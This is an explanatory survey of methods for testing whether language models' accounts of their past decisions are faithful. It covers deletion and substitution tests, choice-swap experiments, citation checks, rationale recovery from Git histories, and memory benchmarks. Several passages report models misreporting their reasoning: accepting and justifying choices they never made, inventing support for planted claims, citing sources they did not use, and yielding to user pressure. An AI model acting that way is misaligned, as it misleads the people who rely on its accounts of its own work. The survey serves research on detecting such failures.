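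Deleting part of the record is a weak test when the reason is easy to guess. If the model gave the memory reason in 95 of 100 answers when shown no record, deleting the log entry could hardly change how often it gave that reason, even if it had read the entry every time.

### Scoring every sentence at once

A real record may have hundreds of passages, and deleting them one at a time takes a separate run for each. *Context attribution* methods estimate how much each part of the text contributed to an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with random deletions:

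1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and calculate how likely the model would be to give its original answer from what remains.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, with different random deletions.
4. Fit a linear model to the results:

log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is 1 if the sentence was kept and 0 if it was deleted, and each weight w is that sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence text in one of the paper's examples. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite scored highest reduced the probability of the answer at least as much as deleting those picked by the other methods tested.

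The extra runs make this take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a successor that avoids most of that computation. It uses attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text. The method uses deletions on a set of training examples to learn which attention weights predict the effect of a deletion, and then scores new answers without deleting anything. Its scores are about as good as those from repeated deletion, but because it learns to predict the effects of deletions, it probably shares their weaknesses.

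One weakness of ContextCite is that it may find no source for a statement that follows from an earlier one. If an answer says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, ContextCite may find a source for the year but none for the age, because the model could work out the age from its own previous sentence. An account that says "A ran out of memory, which left B as the only option" could have the same problem.

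A low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant, but it can also mean that the model already knew its content. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models further on one set of cybersecurity documents, then giving them texts that mixed passages from those documents with passages from others they had held back. They used four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to try to separate the two kinds of passage. The best result was 52%, where guessing gives 50%. None of the methods was designed for this task, so the researchers had to add a rule that turned scores into labels, but the scores barely separated the passages at any cut-off.

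### When the record repeats itself

Suppose the agent's notes also record that A crashed. A tester who deletes only the log entry may find that the memory reason still appears in 90 of 100 answers, and wrongly conclude that the model made it up. An agent's record probably contains many such copies, since notes, commit messages and summaries often restate the logs.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect in long documents with charts and tables. They used questions that models had answered correctly and whose answers relied on a fact stated more than once in the document. They first hid the passage that the benchmark listed as the source, then every copy of the fact they had found. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% stayed correct after the first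 step and 53% after the second, though on only 32 questions. The researchers may have missed some copies, or the model may have been able to answer some questions without the document.

Deleting random parts of the record handles copies a little better than deleting one part at a time. Suppose the model gives a reason whenever at least one copy of it is left. If there are two copies, deleting either one alone has no effect, so both score zero. If each copy instead has an even chance of deletion, a copy makes a difference whenever the other is gone, which is half the time, so each gets half the credit that a single copy would get. With five copies, each gets only a sixteenth, which is easy to miss in a busy log. Duplicates can also get too much credit, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), because they give the method more places to make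 a deletion that matters.

When the record states a fact in several places, the remedy is to find all the copies and delete them together. Yuan and colleagues found that hiding the copies detected automatically achieved 78% of the additional effect of hiding every copy they had marked by hand. Deleting all the copies tests whether the model's answer depends on the fact, but no combination of deletions can show which copy the model read.

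### Planting a different reason

Substitution replaces the reason in the record with another one. The tester could change the log and every copy of it so that A fails by misreading dates, then ask again. If the model now says that the agent chose B because A misread dates, it took the reason from the record. If it still says that A ran out of memory, it is relying on general knowledge. Unlike deletion, this works even when the original reason was easy to guess.

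Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on answers to factual questions. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the documents supplied with the question, changed it throughout the documents, and asked again. In the cases they could decide, the six models repeated the original number between 1.2% and 15.7% of the time. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. All six models are small by current standards, with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the rate for today's leading models could be quite different.

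The experiment also shows why a no-record baseline cannot establish where a particular answer came from. One model could give the right number without any documents for 220 of the claims, but when the documents gave a false number, it followed them in 191 of those cases. So even if a model could have guessed a reason without the record, it may still have taken that reason from the record.

The result depends heavily on how the record is edited. At first, the researchers changed the documents' text but not their titles, so models could still read the true date in a title. Changing the titles too reduced the rate for one model from 18.7% to 8.2%. That model's rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the test partly measures how believable the edit is. The planted reason for choosing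 B should therefore be about as plausible as the original.

Some models also detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model in the study reported the planted number, but also gave the number it had learned and disputed the source. A tester who records only which reason appears would miss this.

A model can also follow a planted claim and then invent support for it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) describes giving models a document with a false claim and checking the reasoning of those that accepted it. Llama 4 Maverick, given a document that placed The Hague in Douglas County, wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. It claimed such independent knowledge in 15.2% of the 363 responses in which it followed the document, or about 9% after correction. In the parser example, a model that reads the planted log entry about the date problem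 might add that a second test confirmed it. The model would make that claim because of the entry, but nothing in the entry would support it.

### Swapping the choice

A tester can also change the decision itself and see whether the model explains a choice it never made, as people did in the experiments with switched faces and jam. Wu (2026) tried this with 15 language models in *Aligning to Illusions*. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better one in each pair and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one and asked it to elaborate.

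Nine of the models accepted the false choice no more than 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 first described response A as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told that it had preferred A.

The models' earlier answers were still in the context, so they could have looked up what they had chosen. In another condition, the earlier answer contained only the choice, without reasons, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for swaps rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also did significantly worse, although six still caught nearly every swap. Wu concludes that detection often depends on matching text rather than on self-monitoring. A model should consult the text when explaining a past decision, but it is worrying that some models had the correct choice in the context and still went along with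 the user.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. When the experimenter correctly named the model's earlier choice but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the models typically gave in about 91% of the time. Changing a choice is different from misreporting it, but a tester who sounds disappointed in one condition and neutral in another will measure the effect of tone as well as that of the record.

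Changing who the record names as its author can also change the result. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, this tendency disappeared, and the model changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33%) as with it hidden (31%). A tester who edits the parser notes should therefore keep the author's name unchanged.

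In Wu's main experiment, the false statement came from the user and the record was still correct. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) is closer to the trick with the photographs because it alters the record, replacing a word in the model's earlier output. None of the 19 models reported a substitution in more than 1.3% of trials, although the swap measurably affected every model's next-word probabilities. The test is hard because the altered text was the only written evidence of what the model had said. If someone changed the commit to "Use A" and edited the notes to match, a later session would have little evidence of the change, except that A is an odd choice after the crash.

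### Citations attached afterwards

An agent could cite a line in its log for each claim, as many systems cite sources. But it could take the memory reason from general knowledge and then look for a log entry to cite. A user who follows the citation will find the crash there either way.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the source supports the claim, and *faithful* if the source also had a causal effect on the claim. They call answering first and finding a source later *post-rationalisation*. They looked for it in Command R+, which Cohere trained to give answers with sources. They took a phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four word pieces long, added it to a document that gave no evidence for the claim, and asked the question again.

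The model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. So the model often cited a document merely because it contained the right words.

These figures are how often one model cited an unrelated document in which text had been planted to test it. They are not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, though they are sometimes read that way. Even when the model cited the planted text, it may have used the original source to answer and then added a careless citation. A similar test for the parser agent would be to put the words "better licence" in an unrelated file and see whether the agent cites it.

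Abbas and colleagues' test identifies claims that did not come from the documents. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims still had a citation, about the same as for claims that did come from the documents, and an entailment checker could not tell the two groups apart. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That cannot fully explain the result, because the edit had removed the original number from every document. For one model, none of the 35 sources cited for such claims contained the number in the answer, and the checker still missed the mismatch. A better checker might have caught it, but the mismatch would not exist if the documents had not been edited.

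They also looked for a faster test that does not require a new answer. The best signals came from comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the documents, and reached an average AUROC of about 0.79. But claims from general knowledge were so rare that at most 45% of the flags were correct. For now, changing the record and asking again is slower but more reliable.

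## Recovering written reasons from software project histories

The tests described so far mostly use documents that contain no decisions, or records that an experimenter has altered. Software projects are closer to the real problem. Version-control programs such as Git store every commit with its date, author and *diff*, the lines of code it added and removed. Many commits are also linked to *issues*, where people report bugs or ask for features, or *pull requests*, where a developer proposes a change and others comment on it. Developers sometimes explained in these discussions why they wanted a change, so a researcher can ask a model for the reason and compare its answer with what they wrote at the time.

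A match shows only that the model recovered the reason the developer wrote down. That reason may be wrong, because the developer may not have known what caused the decision, just as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings didn't know what caused theirs.

### Where developers write their reasons

In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for nine kinds of rationale in the records of 63 commits from five widely used Java projects. They collected each commit's message, linked issues and pull requests, code reviews, and the comments in the changed code, which gave them 291 relevant documents with 2,602 sentences. Two annotators labelled every sentence, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.79 as they refined the rules.

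Only 253 sentences expressed any rationale. Seven of the nine kinds appeared, most of them rarely. The four most common were:

| Kind of rationale | Commits that have it | Only in the commit message | Only in other documents | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: what the change should achieve | 61 | 19 | 1 | 41 |
| Need: why the change was necessary | 34 | 2 | 24 | 8 |
| Alternatives: options that developers discussed but did not use | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
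| Selected alternative: the option they used | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A goal often does little more than describe the change. The need is closest to what a user wants to know when asking "why", but Sun and colleagues found no recorded need for 29 of the 63 commits. They did not search mailing lists or chats, so some of these needs may be recorded elsewhere. The need appeared in the commit message for only 10 commits.

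In one case, the developers of OkHttp, a component that programs use to communicate over the web, removed support for a feature called ALPN. The commit message records the removal but not the reason, which was a bug in Android 4.4 that could crash apps. That explanation is spread across a code comment and two issues, one of which also discusses workarounds. A model that had read only the commit message would have to guess the reason, even though it is on record.

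### How Argus finds and summarises reasons

Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that does this search automatically. It first collects the documents linked to a commit. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then labels each sentence as a goal, a need, an alternative or none of these, and writes a short summary of each kind. The researchers developed the model's instructions on 13 of the commits and tested the tool on the other 50.

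They measured *precision*, the share of Argus's labels that matched the annotators' labels, and *recall*, the share of the annotators' labels that Argus found. Overall precision was 51.4% and recall was 93.2%, but the results were much better for goals than for reasons:

| Kind of rationale | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 76.6% | 95.5% |
| Need | 39.2% | 91.1% |
| Alternatives | 15.4% | 80.0% |

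Argus labelled 130 sentences as needs, but only 51 were. Most of the errors came from mistaking the description of a problem for the motive. For example, one issue reported that debug mode was not logging some information, but the linked commit was a cleanup to remove an unnecessary package. The logging problem was merely mentioned in the same discussion, whereas the crash of parser A is relevant to the choice of B.

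Some of these mistakes may be debatable, because the annotators' rules excluded sentences that only describe the situation in which a problem occurs, and a more lenient reader might have accepted a few. Documents about other changes caused few mistakes. They supplied 17% of the test sentences but only 12 of the 311 that Argus selected.

The labelling errors carried over into the summaries. Half of the 50 test commits had no recorded need, but Argus wrote a need for nine of these commits. It based those needs on real sentences from the project's history, so a checker that only looks for matching facts might well accept them.

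The researchers then repeated the labelling with two newer models and the same instructions. Precision for needs fell to 29.7% with GPT-5.2 and 19.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, while recall hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may read motives into sentences that don't state any. But they had written the instructions for o4-mini. When they rewrote them for GPT-5.2, its overall precision rose from 42.3% to 52.4%, slightly above o4-mini's, so the instructions explain much of the difference, at least for that model. Gemini's overall precision rose only from 29.4% to 32.9%.

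The choice of model mattered far less for the summaries. When all three models received the same labelled sentences, human raters gave them between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 for covering the recorded rationale, and between 3.1 and 3.3 for not adding to it. The hardest judgement, which of several problems motivated the change, had already been made, so the models only had to combine and rephrase a few sentences, which all three did well. They also had no good way to correct a wrong selection. For alternatives, all three got the same poor scores (2.1 and 1.5), probably because they were summarising the same mislabelled sentences.

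Twelve programmers also rated Argus's summaries of changes they did not know. In 29 of 35 ratings, they agreed that the summary helped them understand the reasons for the change. These ratings are weak evidence of whether the reasons were right, because the programmers had no part in the changes. Three programmers asked for the tool to show where its information came from.

### What a diff leaves out

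In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave models only the commit message and the diff, whereas Argus could search the discussions. They selected 30 design decisions that developers had described in three open-source projects (Cassandra, Hadoop and Tajo) and asked Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 to state the decision behind each commit.

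All four models did well on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, scoring above 0.81 out of 1. One of the researchers then read all of Gemini's answers and found that many stated what had changed but not why. In one Hadoop commit, developers had moved a calculation because it was holding up other work. Gemini's answer listed the classes of code involved but left out the delay. Such an answer can still score well because it shares most of its subject matter with the developers' description. Karan and colleagues concede that such measures cannot distinguish reasoning from a paraphrase of the code.

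Showing the models examples of earlier decisions raised Gemini's score from 0.828 to 0.847 and shortened about half of its very long answers, but it did not recover the missing reasons. The examples contained decisions without their reasoning, so they gave the models a style to copy but no new information about the commit.

Earlier work found similar results. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that every model it tested was generally better at describing a change than at explaining it. *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) lists missing context as one cause of poor messages and notes that some changes make sense only with the related issues and pull requests.

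Karan and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models improve, because the reason usually isn't in the commit. They are probably right about the Hadoop case, but not about every case. Gemini also described a Cassandra commit that reused old log files and created new ones in advance, without mentioning that the aim was speed. Programmers usually do these things for speed, so a better model could have offered that as an inference. The study is also small. One reviewer assessed one model's answers, and there is no count of how many answers lacked a reason.

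### Good reasons and actual reasons

A model that has not seen the reason for a decision can often supply a good one. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100 decisions about how to structure software, half from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and half from project discussions on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Each decision came with reasons from the people who had proposed or defended it, whom the study treats as experts. The researchers gave five models the problem and the decision without the reasons, and asked for the rationale. The models could not have memorised the discussions, because all of them were newer than the models' training data.

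They tried a plain request, a prompt that asked the model to weigh advantages and disadvantages step by step, and a team of five agents that could search the web. Here precision is the share of a model's reasons that matched an expert's, and recall is the share of the experts' reasons that the model gave:

| Method | Reasons per decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.55 | 0.278 | 0.627 |
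| Step-by-step prompt | 5.77 | 0.237 | 0.684 |
| Team of agents | 5.31 | 0.267 | 0.715 |

The precision range in the paper's abstract, 0.267 to 0.278, omits the step-by-step prompt. The experts gave only 1.98 reasons on average, so a model that listed five would have had low precision even if it found all of theirs. The models, of which GPT-4 was the best known, were already old when the paper came out, and current models might find more of the experts' reasons.

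About three quarters of the models' reasons matched nothing the experts had written. Zhou and colleagues sorted these extra reasons into three classes:

- *Helpful* reasons are correct and favour the decision, but may not be the most important ones. They made up 64% to 69% of all the reasons the models gave, or about nine in ten of the extra ones.
- *Uncertain* reasons are too vague to judge, or need more context. They made up 4% to 5% of the total.
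- *Misleading* reasons are wrong. They made up 2% to 3%.

These figures are encouraging for an architect who wants to know whether a decision was sound, but they do not show why anyone made it. A reason counts as "helpful" in this scheme if it is a good one, and an invented reason can easily be good. Parser B might have a better licence and a clearer manual than A, which would be good reasons to use it, but an agent that switched to B after a crash may have considered neither. A choice usually has more merits than the person making it had in mind, so a model that lists its merits will produce many true statements that do not explain why the choice was made.

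People's actual reasons are often specific to the project. In one discussion, developers chose the operating system Debian for their software. Besides its general advantages, they considered how much time they would lose moving code from other versions of Linux. According to Zhou and colleagues, the models typically missed such project-specific reasons.

The experts' reasons are an imperfect standard too. Someone who recommends a design on Stack Overflow is trying to persuade the reader and may leave out considerations that mattered. An extra reason given by the model could therefore be a real one that nobody wrote down, but we couldn't tell that from the discussion.

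The models named 63% to 72% of the experts' reasons without having seen them or taken part in the decisions, though the problem descriptions may have contained some hints. High accuracy in an agent's account of its own decisions can therefore be misleading. An agent that correctly explains 70% of its own choices would fail Nisbett and Wilson's test if an outsider could explain them equally well.

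### A team decision kept only in memory

Guessing works less well when general knowledge favours neither option. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) presents NP-Bench, a benchmark that mainly tests whether several agents can work on the same code without interfering with each other. For the benchmark's memory experiment, Muku built a small project with two interchangeable login components. The team had approved one of them, but nothing in the code showed which. In the first session, an agent saved the decision to a shared memory. In the second, a new agent had to choose a component.

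Agents chose the right component in every run with access to the memory and the wrong one in every run without it. This held for both Claude Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with five runs in each condition. Agents without the memory described the options as "a genuine tie" and guessed, while those with it cited the team's policy. A stronger model has no advantage here because, without the memory, it has no evidence to reason from.

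Random guesses would have been right about half the time, and ten wrong in a row would happen only about once in 1,000 tries, so both models probably favoured the same component. If the team had approved that component, the agents would have scored perfectly without remembering anything. A stricter version of the test would switch the approved component in half of the runs.

Muku scored the choice, not the explanation, so the experiment doesn't directly test accounts of past reasoning. The same design could test them, since a team could record an arbitrary reason as easily as an arbitrary choice. Muku also retracts an earlier result in which memory seemed to raise a strong model's adherence to past decisions from 70% to 100%, because the scoring program had searched the replies for certain strings and marked correct replies as wrong. A tester who searches accounts for the word "licence" could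 also score them wrongly, since "the licence played no part" contains it too.

### A pointer from every claim to its source

In many projects, the reasons behind an agent's changes exist only in its conversations with developers, which are often lost when the session ends. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) describes Guo's tool Rekal, which saves these conversations in the project's Git history and links them to the commits they led to.

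To answer a "why" question, an agent using Rekal first searches all sessions for turns (single messages in a conversation) relevant to the decision. It looks for the option chosen, its alternatives and words such as "because", "instead of" and "rejected". A single language model call then puts together the original plan, the options rejected, the constraint that forced a change and the final reason. Every claim includes a pointer to the turn and commit it came from.

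In the parser example, the claim that A ran out of memory would point to the session in which it crashed. The claim that the agent chose B for this reason would need to point to a turn that connects the two, and the claim about the licence should have no pointer. A claim with a pointer can still be false, because a model can attach a real turn to a reason it has invented, much as Command R+ often cited documents only because they contained the right words.

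Guo tested the method on two projects, with 15 questions from developers for each. A separate model judged whether the material gathered was sufficient to answer the question (1 point), partly sufficient (half a point) or insufficient (0). Guo compared several methods, including a plain search for the most relevant sessions and a "structural map", a short description of the project's parts that a model writes from its files and documentation:

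| Method | All questions, project A | All questions, project B | "Why" questions, project A | "Why" questions, project B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering decision turns | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Structural map | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Plain search for sessions | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Gathering decision turns scored best overall, but on the "why" questions it was designed for, it tied with the map on one project and lost to it on the other. This is odd, because Guo writes that the map contains nothing about why. Perhaps the project's documentation gave some reasons, or the judge accepted a plausible basis for an answer. Judging by the scores, each project also had only three "why" questions, far too few to rank the methods. Guo warns that most of the overall differences could also be due to chance. The paper reports no test of whether the cited turns support the claims,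 which users who rely on the pointers would most need to know.

One worked example supports searching widely. The question was why a team had chosen one system over another for running its models. The source code, a plain search and a search with only four terms each provided too little material, but the judge found the result sufficient when the search brought together 30 relevant turns. As with Argus, the outcome depended on finding the right passages. A search for words like "because" will still miss reasons in other forms. Argus, for instance, missed a need that became clear only from two sentences of an issue read together, neither of which described a problem.

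Guo attributes some of the remaining failures to questions sent to the wrong method, and the rest to reasons that nobody had put into words. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes to prevent the second kind of failure by having agents record their reasons in the commit message when they make a change. Stetsenko argues that agents' messages now mostly summarise the diff, and that a model can't recover unwritten reasons, however much text it can read. Each message would have labelled lines for constraints, rejected options and untested behaviour. The parser commit might include "Rejected: A | ran out of memory on a 2 GB file".

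Stetsenko has not yet tested the proposal, but suggests comparing two teams over six months and measuring, among other things, how often agents propose an option that the team has already rejected. The proposal assumes that an agent knows its reasons when it commits the change. The line about parser A would still be the agent's account of its own choice, written minutes afterwards instead of months. Later sessions could read the reason, but someone would still have to test whether the crash had influenced the choice.

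## Memory benchmarks: what long and many-session tests measure

A written reason is useful only if the agent can still find it many sessions later. Many agents rely on a *memory system*, a program that stores selected information from each session and later puts the relevant parts back into the context. Researchers test these systems with memory benchmarks, which pair a long history with questions or tasks that depend on it. The benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent remembers what happened, and an agent that can't remember is unlikely to be able to explain a past decision from the record.

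### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo, published in 2024, has 10 long conversations, each spread over many sessions. The usual test has 1,540 questions, according to *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026). More than half of them need a single fact, and most of the others need several facts or concern dates and order. LoCoMo also has adversarial questions, which a model should decline because the conversation does not answer them. The usual test leaves these out, so a high score on it is no evidence that a system will abstain when it should.

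LongMemEval has 500 questions with answers hidden in a "haystack" of chat sessions that span about 33 months (*Selective Forgetting*, 2026). Some questions concern facts that later changed, so only the latest version is right. The benchmark also includes questions whose answers the user never gave, which the model should decline to answer (*Agent Zero Memory*, 2026).

Scores on these tests can mislead. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) cites an audit of LoCoMo that found wrong reference answers for 99 of the 1,540 questions. The auditors also found that one judge model accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. An invented reason for a decision is typically wrong in the same way, so such a judge would be of little use for checking a model's account of its past reasoning.

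### HaluMem's three stages

LoCoMo and LongMemEval score the final answer. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, first released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026) also scores what the memory system does beforehand. Its 20 fictional users have changing jobs, health and tastes, and language models wrote their conversations with an assistant, about 70 sessions per user. The benchmark has 14,948 labelled *memory points*, which are short statements about a user, and 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked 700 of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct. HaluMem-Long adds irrelevant conversations, which lengthen each user's history from 160,000 tokens (word pieces) in HaluMem-Medium to about a million.

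The memory system processes the sessions in order, and the researchers check it along the way:

- **Extraction** is what the system stores from a session. *Recall* is the share of the required memory points that it stores. *Accuracy* is how much of what it stores is factual, with half credit for partly correct entries.
- **Updating** is replacing a memory when the user's situation changes. The system can make the change correctly, make it wrongly or omit it.
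- **Question answering** uses the 20 stored memories that seem most relevant to each question. GPT-4o answers from them, and the answer counts as correct, wrong or omitted because the memory was missing.

The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors. In these, the assistant mentions something false but plausible about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. The system should not store it:

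false memory resistance = distractors not stored ÷ all distractors

When a system stores a distractor, it records the assistant's claim as a fact about the user. This is source confusion. The parser agent makes the same error when it relies on a licence claim it invented because the claim is in the notes.

These are the results on HaluMem-Medium, in percent:

| System | Extraction recall | Extraction accuracy | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates omitted | Answers correct |
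|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

Every system answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly. Extraction accuracy stayed below 62%, so more than a third of what each system stored was wrong or only partly right. Five of the six systems omitted most updates, mainly because they had never stored the memory that needed changing. Wrong updates were rare, at most about 1%, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength, since few memories reached the updating stage.

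A system can ignore distractors simply by storing very little. Memobase ignored 81% of them but missed most of the real memories too. MemOS stored the most real memories and also more than half of the distractors, and on HaluMem-Long it stored 71% of them. (MemOS comes from the same company as several of the benchmark's authors, and GPT-4o both answered the questions and graded the answers.)

Nearly half of the questions test whether the system makes things up. Of these, 828 ask about a detail the user never mentioned, and another 769 contain a false premise that the system should correct. The systems did comparatively well on both kinds. However, an agent with an empty memory can also correctly say that it doesn't know, so good abstention is impressive only if the system also remembers what it should. On HaluMem-Long, Mem0 stored only 3% of the required memory points but still answered 28%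 of the questions correctly, and questions of the first kind may account for much of that.

### Tracing a false memory to its source

Suppose an agent with a memory system says it chose B for its licence, but that wasn't the reason. A tester who has the correct memories for every session can trace the error. If the false reason first appeared in the store after a session in which nobody established it, the error is in extraction. If the store held the right reason until a later session overwrote it, the error is in updating. If the store is still correct, the error is in either the search for relevant memories or the answer itself. HaluMem doesn't score the search separately, so its results can't distinguish between these last two.

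Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, separated them in an experiment with logs from a simulated grid world. They first gave a model the exact log entries that contained the answer, and it got 46% of the questions right. They then replaced those entries with what a memory system had made of them. Finally, they let the system do its own search:

| Memory system | Original entries | System's version of those entries | System's own search |
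|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |

Most of the errors MemoryBank caused came from losing information during storage. HippoRAG2 kept more of the information but often failed to retrieve it. The model also got more than half of the questions wrong when given the right entries, so neither system caused most of the errors.

Zhao and colleagues also show why memory systems designed for conversation may work poorly for agents. Mem0 extracted four facts from a short text in which a man gives his name, job, favourite food and dog's name, but none from 15 turns of an agent's log. Such a system could also miss a crash in a parser log.

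*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026), the largest of these stage-by-stage tests, tested 20 models on 61,210 questions about 3,065 simulated relationships between a user and an agent. When given the right memories, the models answered between 79% and 96% of the questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memories, average accuracy fell to 48% for open-weight models and 57% for the others.

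The main weakness was again in what the models stored. The open models captured only 15% of the required entries on average, and about four in five deletions were mistakes. Tao and colleagues caution that the gap between the two scores does not show how much each stage contributed, because they tested updating and search with correct memories as input.

### Two meanings of "hallucination rate"

Benchmarks also disagree about what counts as a high rate of invention. HaluMem divides wrong answers by all questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MedMemoryBench*, a test with 20 simulated patients and about 100 medical conversations for each, look only at the questions that the system failed:

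HaluMem's rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions

MedMemoryBench's rate = wrong answers given without abstaining ÷ all incorrect responses

HaluMem's categories allow a close equivalent of the second rate, if omitted answers count as abstentions:

| System on HaluMem-Medium | Correct | Wrong | Omitted | Wrong ÷ all | Wrong ÷ (wrong + omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 53.02% | 19.17% | 27.81% | 19% | 41% |
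| MemOS | 67.23% | 15.17% | 17.59% | 15% | 46% |
| Memobase | 35.33% | 29.97% | 34.71% | 30% | 46% |

MemOS gave half as many wrong answers as Memobase, but the second rate is the same for both. Mem0 does worse than MemOS on the first rate and better on the second. The first rate measures how often users will get a false answer, while the second shows what the system tends to do when it lacks the right one, which matters more for decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down.

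Wang and colleagues report a rate of 69% for Mem0 on medical questions. The comparable HaluMem figure is 41%, and using HaluMem's 19% figure instead would exaggerate how much worse Mem0 does on medical questions. The two tests also used different models to write the answers, so the difference between 69% and 41% may have little to do with medicine.

How a benchmark scores abstentions can also change the ranking. All the questions in DyadMem have answers, and an abstention scores zero, just like a wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score. Qwen3-4B scored 43.6%, ahead of the larger Qwen3.5-9B at 38.1%, although the larger model was better at every separate stage. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 43% of the questions and Qwen3-4B on 16%. When Tao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the retrieved memories supported, Qwen3.5-9B led by 34.2% to 31.7%.

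Over a quarter of Qwen3-4B's correct answers had no such support, but an ordinary accuracy score counts these lucky guesses as fully correct. In an account of a past decision, a lucky guess like this would be a confabulation, even though it happened to be true.

A model can also be too cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 20 models at capturing memories, but it abstained on 42% of the questions and got only 42% right. Kimi K3 abstained on 9%, and 92% of its correct answers had support.

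### The strongest benchmarks of 2026

Newer benchmarks use longer histories, and several take them from agents' work instead of from conversations:

| Benchmark | History | What the agent must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Bench | Logs of agents' actions | Answer 2,496 questions | 72.3% (GPT-5.2 reading the log directly) |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Up to 500 logs of tasks on websites, 115 million tokens | Answer 451 questions | 72.5% (a coding agent that searches the logs as files) |
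| DolphinBench | Several years of messages from three simulated users | Complete 600 tasks | 70.7% (GPT-5.6 Luna with Mem0) |
| DyadMem | About 17 sessions per user on average | Answer 61,210 questions | 74.9% (Kimi K3) |

The scores are similar by coincidence, since the tasks and scoring differ. None of these tests includes the models released in October and November 2026, which may do better.

For two of these benchmarks, researchers checked that the questions required the history. In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave strong models the questions without the logs, and the best model got 14.1% right. They also rewrote ordinary questions to include false premises, such as a feature that other websites have but this one lacks, to see whether a system would notice.

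Rathi and colleagues ran an agent four times on every DolphinBench task, twice with the relevant messages and twice without them. The agent had to succeed in both runs with the messages and fail in both runs without them, which tests whether each task depends on the record. In one task, a user says, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The agent has to recall a message from months earlier about where this user gets coffee on early mornings.

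Most memory tests score answers to questions, as *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out about LoCoMo, LongMemEval and HaluMem. Rathi and colleagues argue that this makes the tests too easy, because the system can infer from a question that it has something to look up. An instruction to order coffee gives no such hint, but a request for the reason behind a decision does, so knowing when to look something up is less of a problem for accounts of past reasoning than for everyday work.

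Mem0, a memory system, also scored very differently on DolphinBench depending on the model and agent program used with it. It reached 70.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna, 47.8% with MiniMax M3, and 32.3% with Claude Sonnet 5 in a different agent program. Mem0's makers created the benchmark, and their product came first in two of the three comparisons.

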